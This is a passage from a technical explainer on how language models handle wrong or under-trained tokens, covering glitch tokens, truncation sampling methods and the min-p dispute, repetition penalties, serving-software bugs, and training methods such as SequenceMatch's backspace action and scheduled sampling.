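Such a repair can't fix *copper* at the end of the ferry prompt, because the word is wrong however the tokenizer splits it. A random-token test can still create the partial token problem by accident, since many tokens are fragments of words. If the added fragment normally occurs inside a longer token, the model will tend to avoid the most natural way of completing the word.

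### Tokens the model hardly knows

A prompt can also end in a token that the model rarely or never saw in training. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from different text, so its vocabulary can include strings that don't appear in the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. Many looked like usernames, game logs or code from online shops.

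Researchers asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had trouble with. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were merely confusing, such as *ysics*, which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so produced much stranger results. ChatGPT repeated *SolidGoldMagikarp* as "distribute", and GPT-3 responded to *StreamerBot* with "You're a jerk." By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT no longer behaved this way.

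Rumbelow and Watkins could offer only a partial explanation, that these tokens had played little part in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this idea to detect such tokens. The network represents each token by an embedding. In many models, learning from a piece of text adjusts the input embeddings of only the tokens that appear in it. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step, still pulls the embeddings of unseen tokens towards zero, so an unusually small embedding is a sign that the token may have been rare or absent in training.

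Other models use the same embeddings for input and output. Training these models keeps pushing down the probability of tokens that are never the right answer, and those tokens' embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of known unused tokens. For both kinds of model, they took the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent. As a check, they ran the test on nearly the whole vocabulary of one model. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were in the 2 percent shortlist.

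They found such tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to matter most. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 10 confirmed cases, while OLMo v1.7, with nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. *SolidGoldMagikarp* failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. A single document can put a string in the vocabulary. Several strange tokens in StarCoder2 came from one file that repeated a long run of dummy Latin to show how long variable names can be.

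### Newer tokenizers

Newer models have the same problem. According to its model card, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss uses an extended version of the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, with 201,088 tokens. Researchers can therefore search gpt-oss for tokens that might also cause errors in OpenAI's closed models. Finke (2025) did this in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* and found that GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", answered with a Malayalam word for "people". Many of the odd tokens had unusually large embeddings, not small ones, so embedding size doesn't reliably identify such tokens in every model.

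The largest recent survey comes from Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, who tested the full vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They flagged 12 to 20 percent of the tokens. This doesn't mean that tokenizers have become much worse since 2024, because a token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Models often misspell or miscount tokens whose meaning they know well. (Tang and colleagues also cite Claude Opus 5 as a current example, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes an unfinished prompt that the model continued like a base model, not an under-trained token.)

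Their repair is the reverse of token healing. It replaces a bad token with several familiar ones that spell the same text, choosing the combination that works best in tests. This fixed 85 percent of the flagged tokens. Stopping the tokenizer from forming the bad tokens worked less well in the two models they tried. It fixed about 40 percent of the bad tokens but broke 6 to 10 percent of the good ones, because the tokenizer builds some good tokens out of bad ones, such as *Infrastructure* out of *rastructure*.

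Unlike *copper*, an under-trained token may mean little to the model even where it belongs. This is a serious handicap when the task is about the token itself, as in a repetition test, but it may matter less when the model only has to continue the text. Tang and colleagues' repair lowered the loss on the 32 tokens after a flagged token by just 3.8 percent on average, though many flagged tokens were only slightly unfamiliar. ZAYA1-8B also mostly ignored stray tokens in its reasoning, some of which were vocabulary entries reserved for future use. However, Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens could make OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o repeat themselves.

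Nobody appears to have compared under-trained and familiar tokens at the end of the same open-ended prompts. A test that draws tokens uniformly from the vocabulary would mix the two. At the rates Land and Bartolo found, 5,000 draws would include about 5 to 50 under-trained tokens. Testers could use their method to find these tokens and score them separately. Cundy and Ermon drew their random tokens from real text, where under-trained tokens are much rarer.

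## Can a different way of sampling prevent it?

Changing the sampling method can only partly prevent the problem. Cutting off the least probable tokens stops a model from drawing most of the wrong tokens it would otherwise generate. It can't remove a wrong token from the prompt, although the sampling method affects how easily the model recovers from one.

### The tail of the distribution

At each step, between one and about a thousand tokens usually hold most of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues call the remaining tens of thousands the "unreliable tail". Together, these tokens come up too often. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1 percent at every step, a 200-token continuation has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one, by the same calculation as in the toy chain.

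Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace the tail to the training loss. That loss grows without limit as the probability of the true token approaches zero. A model that ruled out a token would be penalised heavily if that token then appeared, so it learns to keep a little probability on everything. They describe the result as a mixture:

P(model) = λ × P(real text) + (1 − λ) × Q

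Here Q is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If λ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token that would never appear at that point in real text gets a probability of about 0.0000002. Truncation is meant to undo this smoothing by removing the tokens whose probability comes from Q.

Hewitt and colleagues showed what the tail can do by mixing a uniform distribution into a 5-gram model, which only counts which words follow each four-word phrase. The text was locally coherent until the model drew a word from the uniform distribution. That word created a phrase for which the model had no counts, so it could then draw only from the uniform distribution, and the text became "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". This is the worst possible result of a random-token test. A neural network can do better because it applies what it has learned from similar prefixes.

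Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could occur in real text. But a token can meet that standard and still be a mistake. In the ferry prompt, the plausible mistake *noon* could be far more probable than the tokens in the tail, and a threshold high enough to remove it would also remove many good tokens.

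### Three ways to cut it

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of p. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. All three methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

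Nguyen and colleagues compare top-p and min-p on a distribution that starts with 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. The table applies it to the ferry prompt, with invented tokens and top-k added:

| Next token | Before truncation | Top-k (k = 4) | Top-p (p = 0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 80% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| nine | 7% | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| seven | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| half | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
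| dawn | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The min-p threshold is a tenth of the top token's 80 percent probability, or 8 percent, so *nine* falls just below it. If the top token had a probability of only 10 percent, the threshold would be 1 percent and many more tokens would pass.

The sampling rules differ most at high temperatures. One of Nguyen and colleagues' prompts defines a rainbow and stops at "dispersion of", where the model gives *light* a 98.3 percent probability. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4 percent and raises *moisture* from 0.05 to 2.7 percent. Top-p at 0.9 still allows *moisture*, while min-p at 0.1 leaves only *light* and *sunlight*.

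This assumes that the program applies the temperature before it truncates. If it truncates first, it removes the tail before the temperature can raise its probability. Software packages differ on the order, so the same settings can produce different text.

### Quality against variety

Stricter truncation admits fewer wrong tokens, but it also removes good ones. Holtzman and colleagues point out that no single k suits every prefix. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, while a large k admits unsuitable tokens where only one or two words would fit. Rescaling then makes those unsuitable tokens more probable than before.

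Top-p adapts to the prefix but can be too strict when the model is confident. After *Donald* at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives *Trump* a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token. Hewitt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Epsilon-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.0003. Eta-sampling does the same but lowers the threshold when the model is very uncertain.

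MAUVE can measure the trade-off between quality and variety because its score depends on both. Hewitt and colleagues cite figures from the original MAUVE tests, in which top-p raised the score from 0.589 to 0.878 for GPT-2 small and from 0.845 to 0.936 for GPT-2 Large. They then tuned top-p, epsilon-sampling, eta-sampling and one other method for each of four model sizes. The scores for any one model were within 0.014 of each other, so cutting the tail mattered much more than the exact rule used to cut it.

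People noticed a somewhat larger difference. They read the opening and the last 70 tokens of long texts, and found the eta-sampling ending more plausible in 53 percent of about 300 comparisons and the top-p ending more plausible in 40 percent.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. Their clearest evidence is the accuracy of Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

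| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |

The gap at temperature 1.5 is large, but greedy decoding scored 39.4 percent, more than twice min-p's score at that temperature. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26 percent at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so min-p's lead over top-p may be mostly because the model still gave readable answers.

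Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p, including a study in which 54 people rated short stories for quality and diversity. The original paper had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which were a third of the total. It had also pooled all the truncation settings, including top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and scored badly. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with the other methods at the looser settings. Min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, but in only one after a correction for multiple tests.

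They also ran GSM8K on models from four families, with 31 temperatures and six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. When every method had the same number of attempts to find its best score, min-p scored about the same as the others. With a corrected prompt format, min-p scored highest on 2 of 12 models.

A third objection concerns creative writing judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Nguyen and colleagues reported that, at temperature 1, min-p beat a common baseline 52.0 percent of the time and top-p beat it 50.1 percent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these were the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The margins of error were about 3.7 points, so neither choice changes the comparison much. Min-p's best result, 56.5 percent at temperature 1.5, is outside that margin, but it was picked from about twice as many settings as top-p's best result.

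Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study using full-length stories and software that applies the temperature first. At temperature 3, quality was 5.8 out of 10 with min-p at 0.1 and 1.2 with top-p at 0.9. That is a real advantage, but there seems to be little reason to use that temperature. At temperature 1, the same min-p setting scored 7.6 for quality and 7.0 for diversity. At temperature 2, it scored 7.5 and 7.1, so the extra randomness brought no clear gain in diversity.

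Much of the disagreement is about how to compare sampling methods. Nguyen and colleagues compare them at the same temperature, while Schaeffer and colleagues let each method use its best temperature. Min-p can do better than other methods in the first comparison but only match them in the second.

An independent test supports this reading. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the accuracy of six of them by 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. More of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't give more wrong answers. La Rosa tried truncation on four of these six models. It raised accuracy at 1.3 on all four, and the best method for each model brought accuracy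 back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

La Rosa also tested the truncation methods on six models that had kept their accuracy. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, which span most default settings, no method clearly beat plain sampling. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. Each test had only 50 questions, so La Rosa could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points. The study did not measure variety, so it doesn't show whether min-p makes stories more interesting.

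The collapse also depends on post-training. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model, lost 19. Hermes may recover better from its own wrong tokens, or it may draw fewer of them.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) tries to make truncation less dependent on temperature by cutting where the sorted logits drop sharply. It reports good results at extreme temperatures, but La Rosa notes that in the paper's tests at temperature 1, top-k, top-p and min-p were within a point of each other on GSM8K. *Control the Temperature* (2025) attributes the losses in mathematics at high temperature to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. It proposes selective sampling, which varies the randomness from token to token.

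### When the wrong token is already there

Truncation acts only on the next token. If the ferry prompt ends in *copper*, the program cuts the tail of the distribution that follows *copper*, but *copper* stays in the prefix. If the model's best guesses after it are bad, truncation keeps them. Cundy and Ermon used top-p sampling in their random-token test, and the texts still drifted and, in one case, looped. Token healing changes the prompt, but only in how the program splits it into tokens.

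The sampling method can still affect recovery, as Hewitt and colleagues showed with deliberately damaged prompts. They took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times, so that one prompt ended in "and media proprietor and media proprietor" and so on. GPT-2 then wrote five continuations of each. These are the shares that kept repeating:

| Model | Top-p | Epsilon-sampling | Eta-sampling |
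|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-2 medium | 61% | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-2 Large | 47% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 11% | 12% |

Top-p can make a loop impossible to leave, as it may have done in the Toyota text. Epsilon-sampling keeps other tokens available, and if their combined probability is 3 percent at each step, the text has an even chance of leaving the loop within 23 tokens.

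The damage in this test was a repeated phrase, not a random token, and the models were from 2019. Hewitt and colleagues also counted a text as repetitive if it was very predictable to the model on average, so the count could include some texts that had escaped the repetition. Still, the result shows that the sampling rule that removes the most tokens isn't always the safest after a damaged prompt.

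Lowering the temperature makes wrong tokens rarer but has a similar drawback, because it makes loops harder to leave. Suppose that at each step of a loop, a model gives the token that continues it a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance of following the loop for 20 more tokens is about 1 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and the chance rises to 30 percent. At 0.25, it is 92 percent. Self-reinforcement would raise all three chances.

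Pipis and colleagues say this is why the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend a fairly high temperature. They call raising the temperature a stopgap, because even at higher temperatures the small OpenThinker models wrote much longer solutions than the model they had learned from.

### Penalising repetition

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A common version divides a positive logit by a fixed number and multiplies a negative one by it. Suppose the only candidates are *copper*, which has already appeared and has a logit of 4.0, and *calm*, which has not appeared and has a logit of 3.2. *Copper* then has a probability of 69 percent. A penalty of 1.3 lowers its logit to 3.08 and its probability to 47 percent. A stricter version bans any n-gram that has already occurred, which makes exact loops impossible.

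Contrastive search, a method from 2022, chooses among the few most probable tokens by subtracting a penalty for similarity:

score = (1 − α) × probability − α × highest similarity to an earlier token

The similarity is the cosine similarity between the network's hidden states. With α at 0.6, a token with probability 0.7 and similarity 0.95 scores −0.29. A token with probability 0.2 and similarity 0.4 scores −0.16, so the method picks it instead. Each step takes extra computation because the method needs a hidden state for every candidate. It works better if the hidden states of different tokens are well spread out, and Pipis and colleagues list training methods that encourage this spread among the early remedies for repetition.

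Both methods can do harm where repetition is correct. A program has to spell a variable's name the same way every time, a table needs the same separators in every row, and a contract should not switch to a synonym for *tenant* halfway through. A penalty strong enough to break a loop may also cause errors in these texts. *Qwen-Scope* reports the same difficulty inside the network, where useful repetition and endless loops depended on the same features.

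A repetition penalty could also make topic drift worse. If it applies to words in the prompt, it makes *copper* less likely to reappear, but also *ferry* and *island*. A random-token test that uses a repetition penalty should therefore score topic drift and loops separately.

### When the serving software picks the wrong token

All these methods depend on the software computing the probabilities correctly and drawing from them as intended. In at least two cases, faults in deployed assistants prevented this.

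On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users began receiving nonsense. One user quoted by Gizmodo said that replies would start normally and then "devolve into nonsense". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the problem to an optimisation that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The low-level programs that run the model's calculations gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the model chose "slightly wrong numbers".

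OpenAI opened its investigation after reports of strange responses and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after that. OpenAI did not explain how it found the cause. The incident is weak evidence about recovery from a single wrong token, because the fault could have kept adding wrong tokens.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults of this kind in its Claude models. The first, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August 2025 and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.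 Truncation does not protect against such a fault, because a token with a wrongly high probability is not in the tail.

The second fault was in the truncation step. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, typically at 0.99 or 0.999, and relied on a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be dropped. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It has since switched to an exact method.

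User complaints led to the investigation. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This suggests that a large assistant can often carry on after a stray token, but Anthropic gives no recovery rate. The faults were also intermittent and differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters, which would catch a Thai greeting in an English answer but not a wrong English word.

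## Can training teach a model to recover from a wrong token?

Training can teach a model to delete a random token or to carry on as if it were not there, but the skill seems limited to mistakes like those in the training data. The most direct evidence comes from SequenceMatch, the training method Cundy and Ermon were evaluating when they ran their random-token test.

### A backspace key

SequenceMatch treats writing as a series of actions. Most actions add a token, and one new action, backspace, removes the last one. If the ferry prompt ends in *copper*, the model can undo the damage:

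| Action | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| (prompt) | The ferry to the island leaves every morning at copper |
| Backspace | The ferry to the island leaves every morning at |
| Add *eight* | The ferry to the island leaves every morning at eight |

After a backspace, the program also discards the stored calculations for the deleted token, so the network processes the text as if *copper* had never been there. But the model then has no record of what it deleted. If it chose *copper* itself, it could do so again, because the same prefix gives the same next-token distribution.

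Deletion could still help a lot. In the toy chain, only 36 percent of texts were free of errors. If the model deleted nine out of ten wrong tokens, that share would rise to about 90 percent.

Cundy and Ermon also argue that after some wrong tokens there may be no natural way to continue. If no real text contains "every morning at copper", then every longer prefix containing those words is also off-distribution, however sensibly the model continues. By this strict standard, the model can recover only by deleting the wrong token.

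Training a transformer to use backspace is complicated because the network processes a whole training text at once. During generation, backspace deletes the token before it, so the model never has "at, copper, backspace" as a prefix. Cundy and Ermon therefore feed in "at, copper, at, eight". They give the second *at* the same position number as the first, and a mask stops it and all later tokens from using the first *at* or *copper*.

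### Learning when to delete

Web pages contain no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon add artificial examples to the training texts. At each position, with probability 0.001, they insert a random token from the vocabulary and a backspace before the real next token. A text of 1,024 tokens contains about one insertion on average.

At the position before an insertion, the correct answer is still the real next token, so the model does not learn to produce the random tokens. The correct answer becomes backspace only after the random token. Cundy and Ermon acknowledge that inserting tokens makes training slightly different from generation, but they got better results with these examples than without them.

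The random-token test is therefore very close to what the model was trained to do. The main difference is that the test tokens came from the dataset instead of the vocabulary list.

### The new objective

Maximum-likelihood training ignores prefixes that real text never contains. SequenceMatch replaces its divergence with one that penalises the model for reaching them. Let P and M now be distributions over pairs of a prefix and the next action, P for real text and M for text that the model generates. (Later pairs get slightly less weight, which lets the method handle texts of any length.) Training minimises a chi-squared divergence between P and an even mixture of the two:

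χ² = Σ (P − R)² / R, where R = (P + M) / 2

If a pair never occurs in real text, P is zero and the pair adds M/2 to the sum, so the penalty grows with how often the model reaches it. The same pair would add nothing to KL(P‖M). For whole texts in the toy chain, the chi-squared divergence is 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model's perplexity is almost perfect.

Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute this sum directly. One solution is to train a second network to tell real text from generated text, but such pairs of networks are hard to train. Cundy and Ermon adapted a method from imitation learning, IQ-Learn, that needs only one network. Leaving out a scaling constant and some terms for the end of a text, training maximises

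J = E_real[φ(ℓ(a|s) − γV(s′))] − ½ E_real[V(s) − γV(s′)] − ½ E_model[V(s) − γV(s′)]

E_real and E_model are averages over real and generated text. The prefix is s, the next action is a, and the resulting prefix is s′. ℓ(a|s) is the action's logit, γ is a number just below 1 (0.999 for texts of 1,024 tokens), and φ(x) = x − x²/4. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits after s.

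V also appears in ordinary training, where the log-probability of a token is ℓ(a|s) − V(s). For the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 after "So long and thanks for", V is 2.01 and the log-probability of *all* is 1.2 − 2.01, or −0.81. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the log-probabilities unchanged, because V would also rise by 5.

SequenceMatch subtracts the V of the *next* prefix instead, so the general level of the logits matters. V becomes a score for the prefix, and it is high if the text is likely to continue realistically from there. An action's logit is then its own score plus γ times the V of the prefix it leads to. After *copper*, backspace leads to a prefix with a high V, so backspace should get a high logit.

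The first term of J raises the action's score on real text, but only up to 2, where φ reaches its maximum. The other two terms hold down V at the start of the text, which in effect lowers the scores of what the model generates. Along any one text, the differences V(s) − γV(s′) cancel, leaving only the V of the starting prefix, so in principle it doesn't matter for these two terms whether the text is real or generated. The generated texts matter more in an additional term, which penalises large scores on both real and generated text and brings the mixture R into the divergence.

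Cundy and Ermon first trained the model for 5,000 steps with maximum likelihood on the texts with insertions. Over the next 5,000 steps, they raised the weight on the new objective to 80 percent. They kept a store of 10,000 texts written by the model and trained on each one about eight times before replacing it.

### Where the gain comes from

The 2023 results compare three versions of GPT-2 small. The first was trained with ordinary maximum likelihood. The second, the behaviour-cloning baseline, was trained the same way but on texts containing random tokens and backspaces. The third was trained with the full SequenceMatch method.

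| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.51 | 4.51 | 0.55 |
| Behaviour cloning (random tokens and backspace) | 0.55 | 4.52 | 0.44 |
| SequenceMatch (random tokens, backspace and new loss) | 0.97 | 4.69 | 0.58 |

The random tokens and backspaces alone raised MAUVE by only 0.04 and lowered diversity. The other 0.42 came with the new loss. The 2023 table has no model that used the new loss without backspace, so it doesn't show whether the loss would work as well without it. The model may need a way to delete tokens before a penalty for off-distribution text can help much.

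Cundy and Ermon lacked the computing power to train each version more than once, so part of the difference could be luck. The baseline's score of 0.51 also looks low. GPT-2 small scored 0.878 with top-p sampling in the original MAUVE tests, so the baseline may have been unusually weak, although the settings differed. In other runs, with 512-token texts and GPT-2 models of several sizes, SequenceMatch again had the highest MAUVE scores.

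The advantage was much smaller with Llama-2-7b in the later version of the paper. SequenceMatch scored 0.91, compared with 0.85 for maximum likelihood and 0.89 for unlikelihood training, a simpler method that penalises repetition. The maximum score is 1, so a stronger model has less room to improve.

The method also slows training. A training step took about twice as long as an ordinary one for GPT-2 small and about three times as long for GPT-2 Large, even though Cundy and Ermon trained only the last layer of GPT-2 Large. For Llama-2-7b, it took about five times as long. Some of the extra time goes to generating text, and much of the rest goes to the more complicated loss and masks. Cundy and Ermon suggest that a separate group of processors could generate the texts while training continues, but they did not build this.

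All these scores come from intact prompts. They show that SequenceMatch improves ordinary generation, but they don't measure recovery from a random token.

### What the model did with random tokens

The evidence on recovery consists of a few samples. In the first version of the paper, the SequenceMatch model immediately deleted the random token in four of the five prompts. In the Toyota heading, it deleted the number 113 after "areas of" and wrote *responsibility*, the original word. In the Seattle report, it deleted *total* after "he's calling" and continued "for a dialogue at least inside the city". It also deleted *dwent* from the doughnut post and a cluster of symbols from the North Korea report.

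The exception was *particula* in the court report. The model left the word unfinished and continued "with Brazau's argument". A reader would probably have taken this for a typing error.

Deleting the token did not make the rest of the text good. In the North Korea report, the model then described "face-to-face talks between Trump and Trump" and a country that had launched about 95,000 missiles in less than a month. The Toyota text mentioned a "Prix Super Super 500 Hybrid". None of the five texts ended in a loop, but only one of the maximum-likelihood model's did, so this is weak evidence of improvement.

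Cundy and Ermon printed no samples of the behaviour-cloning baseline's text after a random token. That model was trained on the same deletions, so it might have done just as well. If so, the random tokens in training would explain the deletions, and the new loss would explain the better text on intact prompts. Running the baseline on the same prompts would be an easy way to find out.

In one continuation of an intact prompt, the model also used backspace on a token of its own. It wrote "skeptical of any measure", deleted *measure* and continued with "possible future partnerships". *Measure* was a good word there, so this shows that the model can revise its own text, but not that it can recognise a mistake.

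The later version of the paper adds an arithmetic test. According to the text, three of the four printed answers are correct, but the table appears to show only two. Either way, four examples are too few to establish a success rate.

### Random mistakes and plausible ones

A larger test of deletion suggests that models mostly learn to remove the kinds of mistake they practised on. *Reviser* (2026) describes small language models that write by moving a cursor and inserting or deleting tokens. Some of them also had self-correction training, in which the wrong tokens came from nearby text. The researchers then planted one mistake, as if the model had just typed it, and measured the probability that the next action would be to delete it:

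| Last token typed | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 0.85–0.87 |
| A token from nearby text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| A plausible substitute chosen by GPT-2 | 0.05 |
| The correct token | 0.04 |

Models without self-correction training never deleted anything. Models with it were about three times as likely to delete a token taken from nearby text as a random token, although a random token should be easier to recognise as wrong. The SequenceMatch model, which was trained on random tokens, deleted four out of five of them. It differs too much from the other self-correcting models to compare their deletion rates directly, but the pattern fits the idea that deletion is a narrow skill.

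The models hardly distinguished plausible substitutes from correct tokens. In many cases they may have been right to treat them alike, since a substitute to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability often makes a good sentence. But a model like this would probably leave *noon* in place at the end of the ferry prompt, where only the earlier word *morning* makes it wrong.

The *Reviser* models could also go back and change earlier text, but they almost never did. Of their 68,526 deletions, all but 15 removed the token they had just typed. To correct *noon* several words later, a model would have to move the cursor back or delete the good words in between.

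Diffusion language models could avoid this limit, because they repeatedly revise a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds insertion and deletion to such a model. In one example, the researchers inserted the Indonesian word *rumah* ("house") into a school math problem, after "3 bolts of blue". This pushed the last word, *white*, out of the passage. The model deleted *rumah*, which moved the other words back into place, and then filled the gap at the end with *white*.

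The example comes from a list of successful repairs, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Repairing *rumah* is also easier than recovering from a random token at the end of a prompt, such as *copper*, because the model could use the words after *rumah* as well as those before it.

### Training on the model's own tokens

The other methods have no backspace, so the wrong token stays in the text. The oldest, scheduled sampling (2015), mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes to reduce exposure bias. At each position, the prefix receives the model's token with probability β and the real one otherwise. The training target is always the next token of the real text. If the text reads "every morning at eight from the harbour" and the model's token *nine* replaces *eight*, the model learns to continue with *from*.

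Scheduled sampling teaches the model to continue after a wrong token, but it can also teach the model the wrong distribution of text. Ferenc Huszár argued in 2015 that the method's training objective does not favor the true distribution, so the model would not learn it even from unlimited data.

For example, suppose half of a language's texts are "salt pepper" and half are "bread butter". When the real text is "bread butter" but the model's own first token, *salt*, replaces *bread*, the correct answer is still *butter*, so the model learns that *butter* can follow *salt*. If β is 0.2, the model's token replaces the real one a fifth of the time and is the wrong word in half of those cases. *Butter* is then the correct answer after *salt* 10 percent of the time, and a model that learns this perfectly writes a mismatched pair in one text out of ten. If β is 1, it writes mismatched pairs half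 the time.

Maximum-likelihood training would learn this language without any mismatches. Scheduled sampling makes sense only if it improves recovery enough to outweigh the errors it introduces, which is more likely when β is small.

Scheduled sampling is also slow. With real prefixes, a transformer can process all the positions in a text at once, but it has to generate its own tokens one at a time. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* that this is why developers have not widely adopted the method for large models. Their version, batch-scheduled sampling, prepares the mixed texts in bulk between rounds of training. They set β at 0.2 and combine the new loss with the ordinary one.

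They also propose a method that avoids Huszár's problem in another way. The model first writes a complete answer by itself. The same model then gets the reference answer in its prompt and, at every position of its own answer, predicts the token that should come next. It trains on the corrections where these predictions differ from what it wrote. In one example, the model calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. With the reference answer in its prompt, it corrected the second 4 to a 2, which gives 482,000.

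This is similar to DAgger, except that the expert is the model itself with access to the reference answer. The correction is based on what the model wrote instead of on an unrelated position in the real text. But its quality depends on how well the model can use the reference answer, and it doesn't help if the model doesn't identify where it went wrong.

Cen and colleagues tested both methods on Mistral-7B with two sets of mathematics problems:

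| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 13.1% |
| NEFTune (random noise in the token embeddings) | 55.9% | 12.1% |
| SPIN (real answers against the model's own) | 46.3% | 6.9% |
| Batch-scheduled sampling | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| Correction with the reference answer | 59.4% | 13.8% |

Adding random noise to the embeddings did not help, and neither did SPIN, which also uses the model's own answers. So what the model learns from its own text matters more than whether it trains on that text. The two new methods gave modest gains, some of which may come from an extra round of training that the ordinary model did not get.

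The gains may also shrink in later training. On a test of general questions, batch-scheduled sampling beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one percentage point. After preference alignment, the model trained with batch-scheduled sampling scored 13.9 percent and the ordinary model scored 14.1 percent. The correction method still led, at 15.9 percent.

In these experiments, the wrong tokens in training were ones the model itself had chosen, and they usually fit the text much better than *copper* does. Training on them should help more with errors in normal use than with a random-token test, which none of the experiments included.

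### Penalising repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, targets the repetition that can follow a wrong token rather than the wrong token itself. In its sequence-level form, the model continues a text, and the loss penalises any token that completes a phrase the model has already used. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the token. It rises from about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 2.3 at a probability of 0.9, so the loss acts most strongly on loops that are already hard to leave.

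In the Llama-2-7b comparison, unlikelihood training raised MAUVE from 0.85 to 0.89, two-thirds of the gain from SequenceMatch. Cundy and Ermon agree that it works well in practice, but object that repetition is not always unnatural. Repetition penalties in sampling have the same weakness. The comparison did not test unlikelihood training with random tokens. The method could make the model less likely to loop after *copper*, but it doesn't train it to return to the ferry.

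### Going back a whole step

A mistake in reasoning is often an entire step, so deleting a single token is not enough to remove it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained models to reject such steps in Countdown, a number game. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as 12 from 15, 50, 9 and 32.

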